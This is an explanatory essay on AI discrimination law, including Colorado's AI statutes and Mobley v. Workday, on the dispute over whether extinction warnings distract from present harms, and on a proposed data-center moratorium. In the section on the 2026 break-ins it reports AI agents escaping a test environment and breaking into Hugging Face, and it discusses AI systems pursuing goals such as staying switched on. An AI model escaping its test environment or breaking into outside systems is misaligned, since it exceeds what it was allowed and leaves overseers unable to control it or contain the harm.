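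### Audits, assessments, lawsuits and bans

One way to get the numbers these tests require is an independent audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an outsider calculate the selection ratios by race and sex every year, and to publish them. Fines run up to $1,500 a day per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer initially decides whether its tool does. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city for a 2024 study and found audit results from 18. The state comptroller later criticized the city's enforcement. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible ones.

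An impact assessment requires less work from outsiders because the company itself records what a system is for, what data it uses, whom it could harm and what the company has done about those risks. This can catch a problem before anyone loses a job, but the company is evaluating its own system, and people who distrust it will want an auditor or a regulator to read the assessment.

A right to sue doesn't depend on officials' willingness to act, and a court can force a company to hand over data that no applicant could get by asking. But lawsuits are slow, and statistical experts are expensive.

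Bans don't depend on statistics. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and in 2019 San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition. A ban makes most sense when better accuracy wouldn't remove the objection. After *Gender Shades*, the companies made their programs more accurate on dark-skinned faces, but that doesn't address the objection of a Black protester who doesn't want the police to identify her at all.

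### The AI Civil Rights Act

Democrats in Congress have put most of these tools into one bill. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Representative Yvette Clarke of New York and others reintroduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act on December 2, 2025. GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that the bill would ban companies from offering, licensing or using discriminatory algorithms, require independent audits, and let people appeal an AI decision to a human. Companies would have to test their algorithms before and after deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025).

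The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and individuals could all enforce the bill. That overlap is valuable to anyone who expects little from the FTC under Trump. *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the bill would also set minimum protections that states could strengthen. But its five Senate sponsors are all Democrats, and in September 2026 LegiScan's *US SB3308* (2025) still listed it as waiting in committee.

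### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to carry out yearly impact assessments. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, arguing partly that the law would force it to make its chatbot, Grok, conform to the state's idea of fairness. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. In May, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189.

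The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) details. From January 1, 2027, the law applies to decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. A company must give notice that it uses an automated system. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, let the person correct wrong data and have a human review the decision.

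The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires reviewers to consider primary evidence and bars them from defaulting to the system's output. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) therefore undersells the review by calling the framework "notice-only". The standard is stricter than California's for firings, and it covers hiring. But companies must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and they don't have to correct a score or prediction.

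The more serious loss is that companies no longer have to look for discrimination. A rejected applicant will learn that software ranked her, but not whether it ranks women lower than men. She can still sue under the state's older anti-discrimination law, but the new law gives her no additional right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review rules, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time.

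Businesses and advocates then disagreed over the details. An October 2026 draft of the rules presumed that a score had influenced a decision if the manager saw the score and the decision matched it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for a narrower presumption and at least a year to comply, and complained that the state had not estimated the cost. EPIC and two other groups wanted stronger rules. The Chamber's request for a cost estimate was reasonable. But without some presumption that the score influenced the decision, employers could play down its role, as they may in California.

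Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that Colorado adopted final rules in November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the court to block the law. Under a court order that both sides accepted, the attorney general can't pursue violations that occur before the judge rules on that request or in the two weeks afterward.

### The federal retreat

In its complaint against the first Colorado law, the Justice Department also attacked disparate impact. It argued that a company can prevent unequal outcomes only by making decisions based on race and sex, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. The argument has some force against a company that adjusts its software until the racial totals match. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had scored well.

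But a company can often shrink a disparity without judging any applicant by race, by dropping a factor such as employment gaps for everyone. Federal law already bars employers from setting different passing scores for different races, so a company has to improve the test itself. Colorado's repeal left the constitutional question undecided.

Federal agencies have stopped bringing many of these cases. In April 2025 Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact cases. An order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's, as Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* recounts. But a president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so workers can still sue. The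 drop in federal enforcement has made private lawsuits, and one in particular, far more important.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability who applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday's recruiting software. All of them rejected him. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection came at about 1:30 in the morning on a weekend, which persuaded him that no human had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

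Workday replied that it only sells software and its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had allegedly given it some of the work of choosing and rejecting applicants. On June 22, 2026 she refused to dismiss most of an amended complaint (Black Enterprise, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026). Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. Workday says its tools consider only qualifications, not protected traits, but that doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact, since the plaintiffs allege that the software uses stand-ins for those traits, such as employment gaps.

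The parties in the Workday case now dispute whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim, and the plaintiffs want classes for race, sex, age and disability that could include millions. They argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide for all applicants at once whether that logic has unequal effects, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. In November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the group that had joined the age claim. It said that two companies had built the three disputed features and that each customer chose whether and how to use them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin is due to hear the matter in March 2027.

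Workday has a point that its customers' choices affect the disparity between older and younger applicants. Two employers could get identical scores for identical applicants but set different cutoffs. If one interviews everyone who scores above 50, it might take 90 of 100 younger applicants and 80 of 100 older ones, so the older applicants' selection rate is 0.89 times the younger applicants' rate. If the other interviews only those above 80, it might take 30 younger applicants and 15 older ones, and the ratio falls to 0.5. The plaintiffs can answer that the scores were the same at both employers and that a court can examine those scores. If Lin sides with Workday, most of the 15,000 will probably give up, because proving a pattern costs more than one person is likely to win.

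### Where frontier models fit

Civil-rights groups approach frontier models through the same decisions. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) supports the AI Civil Rights Act, and Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference, attended the bill's launch. The bill would cover a general-purpose model when a company offers or uses it for decisions such as who gets a loan. It wouldn't license developers or limit what they may train. In 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint for a deaf Indigenous woman who said that an automated video interview had kept her from being promoted at the software company Intuit. HireVue, which supplied the interview system, denied the claim. A group can support such a complaint, or the bill, without taking a view on licensing frontier models. EPIC has taken a view, because it helped write the *Zero Trust* framework, which would require developers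 to show that their systems are safe before release.

General-purpose models can discriminate. In 2024 Bloomberg had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now long out of date, rank fictional résumés that differed only in the name. For a software-engineering job, it ranked names common among Black women first 36 percent less often than those of the most favored group. For human resources jobs, it rarely ranked men's names first.

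People who fear catastrophe object that rules about uses come too late. A laboratory might train a model that can help design a biological weapon, and thieves might steal it before any employer or landlord has used it in a way the rules cover. Colorado's law excludes systems that a company develops only for research or its own internal purposes. It also excludes general chatbots whose makers don't intend them for important decisions and forbid such use in their terms, so a frontier developer can stay outside the law by writing a suitable policy.

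Defenders of use-based rules reply that harm can be measured only in context. GPT-3.5 favored different groups for different jobs, and the two employers above got different ratios from identical scores, so no laboratory could have certified the software as fair before it knew the job and the passing score. They are right about discrimination, although a developer can still catch crude bias by swapping names on résumés. Their argument is much less convincing for weapons, because testers can find out whether a model gives workable instructions for making a pathogen without knowing who will ask for them. The pre-deployment testing in the AI Civil Rights Act doesn't cover this danger, because it concerns harm to people's rights in decisions about them. Addressing both dangers requires a second law for the laboratories, which is compatible with the civil-rights argument.

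### Who is responsible for a modified model

Rules about how AI is used also have to specify who is responsible when several companies have shaped a system. This is hardest with open-weight models, because the lab may not know who has retrained its model. Colorado's law has no special clause for open models, but its general definitions give fairly clear answers, which depend on whether a change gives the system a new purpose rather than on how much of the model changed.

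| What happens to the open model | Who counts as the developer | Who may be liable for discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| A software company turns a general model into a résumé ranker and sells it to an employer | The software company | The software company and the employer |
| An employer turns a general model into a résumé ranker for its own use | Probably nobody | The employer |
| A laboratory markets a model for ranking résumés, and an employer retrains it on its own past hires | The laboratory | The laboratory and the employer |

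In the last case, the employer's records may have introduced the bias, but the employer is still using the model for the job the laboratory advertised. A court would divide the blame according to each party's fault, presumably assigning most of it to the employer. Neither party can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, because the law voids such terms.

Dividing liability between an employer and a software company can leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose a court awards a job applicant $100,000 and finds the software company 60 percent at fault and the employer 40 percent. If the software company then goes bankrupt, she may collect only the employer's $40,000, unless another law makes the employer pay the full award.

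In the first two cases the laboratory will usually owe nothing, even if the bias was in the model from the start. That will irritate people who distrust large AI companies, since the laboratory may have the most money and is often the only one that knows what went into the training data. But making it pay for harm caused by other people's changes to the model would be unfair and would discourage anyone from publishing weights. A better rule might hold the laboratory responsible for defects it knew about and did not disclose.

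The law requires a developer to describe the data that trained its system, but only "to the extent known". A software company that builds on Switzerland's Apertus can find out what that data was, because the Swiss team published the means to reconstruct it. A company that builds on a model whose maker released only the weights can truthfully tell the employer that it doesn't know.

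## The charge that existential-risk talk distracts from present harms

Many critics on the left believe that talk of human extinction makes it harder to deal with the harm AI already does, although a legislature could pass laws on both hiring software and frontier laboratories. Their dispute with those who warn of extinction intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. In the letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories asked whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

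The letter cited a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. Three days after the letter appeared, DAIR (2023), the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, published a reply by Gebru and three of her co-authors on the paper, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary minds and ignored what companies were doing to people now.

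In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). People who already distrusted the companies asked why chief executives were warning about their own products.

Critics have given several answers, which they often run together although each needs different evidence.

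| Claim about extinction warnings | What would support it |
|---|---|
| They draw attention from present harms | Lawmakers, funders or newsrooms do less about those harms than they otherwise would |
| They advertise the product | The warnings bring companies investment or customers |
| They justify rules that favor incumbents | The resulting rules burden newcomers more than established companies |
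| They express an objectionable ideology | The warnings make sense only to someone who accepts that ideology |
| Interested money spreads them | Donors with a stake in AI companies pay for the warnings' reach |

AI could still be dangerous if every one of these claims were true.

### Do the warnings distract people?

The Stochastic Parrots statement on the pause letter listed three current problems that the letter left out: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It also expressed concern that people would be distracted from who is responsible. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a mind may blame the chatbot for what it does, but the statement places accountability "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

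In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings make ordinary people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short lead text. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

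Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years and the impact they would have. This table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating:

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
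| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the effects that appear by luck when researchers test many hypotheses. Both increases in the top row remained statistically significant, as did the February increase in the second row. The drop of 0.42 in May fits the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

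This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who learns about extinction stops caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can give every harm a 9, whereas a Senate committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. The participants also read five headlines once, which is a poor test of the effect of years of coverage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has described the danger in Congress as having "one shot" at a technology before lawmakers move on.

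Later research has not filled this gap. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments provide evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings are unlikely to monopolize the public's attention, but this evidence, too, is about the public and not lawmakers.

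The actions of lawmakers and funders after the 2023 warnings give little support to the claim that existential-risk talk distracts from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. A House of Lords committee in Britain said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concerned dangers related to extinction or loss of control. This evidence is not proof, because nobody knows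 what these institutions would have done without the warnings.

In the autumn of 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which regulates frontier developers, and about two weeks later vetoed the first No Robo Bosses bill. His stated objections to that bill had nothing to do with extinction, even though the sequence seems to fit the critics' charge, and he signed a narrower version a year later. In Colorado, the companies and officials who fought the state's AI anti-discrimination law mostly wanted less regulation of any kind.

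Musk is a better example for the critics. He signed the 2023 letter, and his company xAI later sued to block Colorado's law. His case shows that a person can warn publicly about the end of civilization and still resist rules on AI in hiring, though it doesn't show that his warnings weakened the law.

### Do they sell the product?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The argument is that a critic who warns that a chatbot may take over the world has accepted the seller's claim that it is extraordinarily powerful. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this argument at length in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Phillips (2026) writes in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that they consider AI an elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents citations, and that they try to debunk talk of existential risk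 as a scam.

In *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power*, Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argue that investors keep paying for bigger data centers because artificial general intelligence (AGI) always seems close. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, though OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a definition based on $100 billion in profits. In the chapter's view, warnings about existential risk also keep investors paying, by making flawed systems look all-powerful. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it.

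It is plausible that warnings of extinction attract investment, but the evidence is mostly that the two rose together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the faster development that followed made more people afraid. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether investors put more money into companies that warned of extinction than into equally capable ones that didn't. Meta would be a useful comparison, since it spent heavily on AI while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed such fears.

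The warnings have not ruined the companies that make them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. The Seattle Focal's *UW's Emily Bender* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on Wall Street about two months later. Investors may have found the warnings exciting, or may have ignored them and looked at the revenue.

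Advertising of this kind would also be risky, because telling people that a product could kill everyone invites lawmakers to ban it. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, the product the companies most want to build. An executive who thought the bill had no chance of passing might still accept that risk.

The socialist writer Richard Seymour makes a more careful version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he argues that their warnings depend on a confusion about goals. Engineers may say that a model "wants" to reduce its errors, as someone might say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, but this only describes what the machine regularly does. Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger mistake that description for a real inner cause, which can then produce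 further goals such as staying switched on or gathering resources.

Unlike speculation about marketing, the objection that AI systems have no desires would undermine the warnings themselves if it were right. But the danger doesn't require an inner life. A chess program has no desire to win, yet it will take an opponent's queen because capturing pieces usually leads to winning. People who worry about AI expect something similar from a system trained to complete long tasks, since money, computer access and not being interrupted are useful for almost any task. Experiments can test whether a given model behaves this way, regardless of whether "goal" is the right word.

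Calling a language model "autocomplete" also does little to settle whether it is dangerous, because a program that works by predicting the next word can produce the code for a working cyberattack. The best criticism in *The AI Con* is of companies that sell unreliable software for serious work, such as deciding who gets benefits. A system too unreliable for that work can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

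### Do they lead to rules that favor incumbents?

Many critics suspect that companies warn of catastrophe to be regulated on their own terms. Altman, for example, urged Congress in 2023 to require licenses for advanced AI. Deborah Raji, who had repeated the *Gender Shades* test with Buolamwini, said that only some companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench existing monopolies (Bordelon, 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*).

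The charity Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the work on catastrophic risk, replied that rules for frontier models would cost the richest companies most and wouldn't affect startups, because startups build less dangerous systems. Both predictions could be right about different rules. A rule that covers only the few most expensive models would exempt a small company until it tried to compete with OpenAI, and antimonopolists care about the rule's effect at that point.

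The companies also disagreed about what they wanted. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, opposed licensing in 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". And someone who believes AI could cause extinction can support a ban, which would stop the incumbents first, or strict liability for accidents, instead of licensing.

Brennan, Kak and West point to another way that talk of existential risk helps AI companies. If AI is a terribly powerful weapon, the government has a reason to make sure China doesn't get it first, and therefore to help American companies with permits, energy and export controls. People who fear extinction may consider such a race the worst possible response, but politicians can accept their claim that AI is powerful and ignore their advice.

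### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the beliefs behind the warnings. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the older movements hope that technology will transform human beings and carry their descendants into space. Effective altruists try to do the most good per dollar, and longtermists hold that the distant future should weigh heavily in moral decisions today. Gebru and Torres group these movements together because many people belong to several of them.

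In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that racist and ableist attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to escape accountability. Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors had earlier pointed out that a footnote in the pause letter listed eugenics as "potentially catastrophic", although it had already been a catastrophe.

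Gebru and Torres criticize both the people who warn of extinction and the enthusiasts who think AGI will bring paradise, and they see the two camps as products of the same tradition. This helps explain why some of the people most frightened of AGI founded companies to build it, which puzzles many outsiders. These founders expected someone to build AGI and thought the outcome would be better if they built it first.

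The argument is strongest as a criticism of longtermist priorities. If the future could contain a trillion people, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would count as saving 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. By that reasoning, almost no present injustice can compete for money or attention, however certain it is. A civil-rights group has good reason not to let officials who reason this way set its budget.

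But people can object to extinction without relying on this arithmetic. If Hubinger is right, the people at risk in the next ten years include most of those now working in warehouses, waiting for benefits or looking for a job. Bernie Sanders has taken up warnings about extinction but has shown no interest in colonizing space. A belief can also be true despite disreputable origins. Eugenicists, for example, did much to develop modern statistics, which civil-rights lawyers now use to prove discrimination.

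Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, and to give up on building a machine that does everything. This is close to what some of their opponents want, since a researcher who followed the advice would not build the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban.

### Who pays for the warnings?

Bordelon's 2023 investigation for Politico is the best evidence that money from people with a stake in AI spreads warnings about existential risk. He found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Bordelon says Open Philanthropy effectively created, setting aside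 nearly $3 million for the first group.

Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone directly from a job at OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, more than $15 million that spring to the RAND Corporation for work on AI and biosecurity, and $5.2 million to the group that organized the one-sentence statement on extinction.

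The donors had ties to the companies too. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

Horizon said that it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into his charitable work. That reduces his financial motive, but he would still gain influence if Anthropic succeeded.

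Bordelon established that the network existed and that its members worked on AI policy, but not that the fellows had displaced a particular bill on discrimination or privacy. His story also points to a more general problem, which is that Congress has so few technical experts of its own that outsiders can fill the gap. A separate fellowship, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, placed AI staff in Congress with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The objection to Moskovitz's fellows applies at least as strongly to those staff. Horizon's director said that he would prefer government offices to have permanent experts, which center-left advocates of an in-house AI service have also proposed.

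The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also had a donor with an interest in a pause. The Musk Foundation gave it about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. Musk started xAI in 2023, the year of the letter, so a six-month pause for the leading AI companies would have suited him.

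### Motives and independent scientists

These findings about money or ideology cannot show that a warning is false. Tobacco companies had a motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but studies of smokers, not that motive, proved them wrong. If funding were enough to discredit an argument, the critics' arguments would be discredited too, because DAIR depends on foundations and Mitchell was working for an AI company when she criticized the letter.

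Motives do matter when outsiders can't check a claim. If Anthropic reports that a model did something alarming in a private test, readers have to take its word for both the behavior and the conditions that produced it. The company's interest in seeming powerful or responsible is a reason to let independent researchers repeat the test, but not to assume that it was staged.

Some people who share the worry have little to gain from it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, and in September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". Bengio is a university professor. Hoes and Gilardi cite an older survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Phillips, a socialist writing for other socialists, also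 cites the governor of the Bank of England and Britain's AI Security Institute, though the governor was warning about the banking system, not extinction.

Bender answers that journalists look for expertise in the wrong place. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports her complaint about how "expertise is being constructed" in news about AI. Journalists listen respectfully to people in the industry whether they promise paradise or doom, but present critics as token skeptics.

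She is right that building neural networks doesn't qualify someone to predict how armies, governments and markets would respond to a dangerous machine. Hinton's 10 percent estimate is an informed guess, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. But reassuring guesses are uncertain too, and someone who rejects his number still has to decide what chance would be small enough to ignore.

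*Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies with a standard principle of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Engineers design dams for floods that may come once in a thousand years. The principle is sound but limited, because anyone can invent a terrible outcome and demand money to prevent it. Warnings about AI therefore need a believable path from present systems to disaster. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, asked for such a path when he wrote that he was confused about how AI would kill everyone, and that is a better question than who funds the warnings.

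### After the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also reached outside networks during tests. People who had warned about losing control of AI saw this as confirmation. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group close to effective altruism, says that real events are now supporting arguments that were once theoretical.

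The best-known critics did not change their minds. Gebru called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). She still thought the incident was serious. She had expected someone to go to prison, and complained that the press was writing about "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Seymour dismissed the risk of AI as "100 percent bullshit" after the September warnings. In November, Bender was still saying that hype steered regulators toward hypothetical dangers while workers and public services suffered real harm.

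Other writers on the left broke with them. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Jacobin published Seymour's article and Phillips's reply to that way of thinking within days of each other. Phillips accepted that the industry exaggerates but asked readers to look at the new evidence anyway, pointing out that the wolf eventually comes in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

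The break-in is hard to reconcile with the view that loss of control is purely imaginary. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The theory that OpenAI arranged or welcomed the incident as publicity is weak, because the company lost control of its software, harmed a partner and drew Congress's interest. Casey Newton makes this case in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, where he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. However, agents that break into a company to do better on a test are a long way from agents that could kill everyone, so establishing the larger danger takes much more argument than this incident provides.

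Gebru's point about blame still holds after the incident, which may even strengthen it. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* describes superintelligence as an "accountability sink", which absorbs blame so that no person has to. Readers who see a headline about a rogue model may wonder what the model was thinking. It would be at least as useful to ask who approved the test, who was supposed to be watching it, and why the company took days to notice. Newton agrees with Gebru on this point. He holds that the laboratories are responsible for what their models do, and also that they don't fully control them.

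### A shared cause

A company that releases a product it can't control is negligent whether the product rejects Black applicants or breaks into a competitor's servers. This is the best reason for people who distrust AI companies to take both dangers seriously. A manager who skips a month of bias testing because a rival is about to launch will be tempted to skip a month of security testing for the same reason. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots coauthors had harshly criticized, responded to the break-in much as she did. He compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container, and said the public should demand accountability and stronger safeguards instead of admiring the chemical.

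Present harms can also add to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI may make other catastrophes more likely through its effects on politics and society. For example, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts will find it harder to respond to a pandemic or avoid a war. On this view, someone who works to curb misinformation is also reducing existential risk, even if they dislike the term.

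Even in 2023 the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. The pause letter said that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The Stochastic Parrots reply quoted that line with approval and added that academics dependent on Silicon Valley money should not make these decisions either. Both wanted ways to identify synthetic media. The reply also asked companies to disclose their training data and model designs, which would help outside researchers look for dangerous abilities as well as bias.

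Efforts to address existential risk and present harms still compete for some resources. An inspector who spends the year testing whether AI agents can escape from a laboratory will not be checking how a landlord's software treats families with children, and an agency can learn almost nothing about one from a test for the other. Some measures serve both purposes, such as protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents, and a coalition could start with those. It would then have to divide the inspectors, which requires judging how likely and how bad each harm is. The coalition can't base that judgment on distrust of the companies, because the distrust applies equally to both.

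## Moratoriums on AI data centers

Some on the left want a moratorium on AI data centers to address both present harms and existential risk. It would stop companies from building the facilities where they train and run models until lawmakers had passed rules for the technology. The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025 and was mostly "out of hand dismissed", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. Five months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose one.

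### Why stop construction?

Most people never see a company train a model, but they can see a data center being built. A data center needs land, water, a permit and a grid connection, and the company can't move it once construction has started. Local officials can therefore delay a project when delay is expensive. If a company has bought $3 billion of chips that lose a fifth of their value in a year, it loses about $50 million for each month it has no building to put them in.

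Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building-trades council and supports data centers, advises towns to ask for better plans or millions of dollars for schools. "If you don't ask, you're never gonna get," he said in WTOP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026). But a town can't write federal rules on AI, and a company that dislikes its terms can try another town.

A national moratorium would prevent companies from getting around a local ban by building in another town. It would also affect lobbying. Companies that don't want regulation now benefit when Congress does nothing. Under a moratorium, they would need a new law before they could build, so they would have a reason to stop lobbying against one.

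The AI Now Institute's criticism of ever larger models also applies to data centers, because larger models need larger data centers. The institute has published a policy toolkit for states and towns that want to stop data center expansion.

### The terms of the bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on March 25, 2026. Its opening findings, which give the reasons for the law but impose no duties, mostly quote the industry and its scientists. Geoffrey Hinton gives AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity, Dario Amodei warns that it could displace half of entry-level office workers within five years, and Larry Ellison of Oracle predicts that constant recording will keep citizens "on their best behavior".

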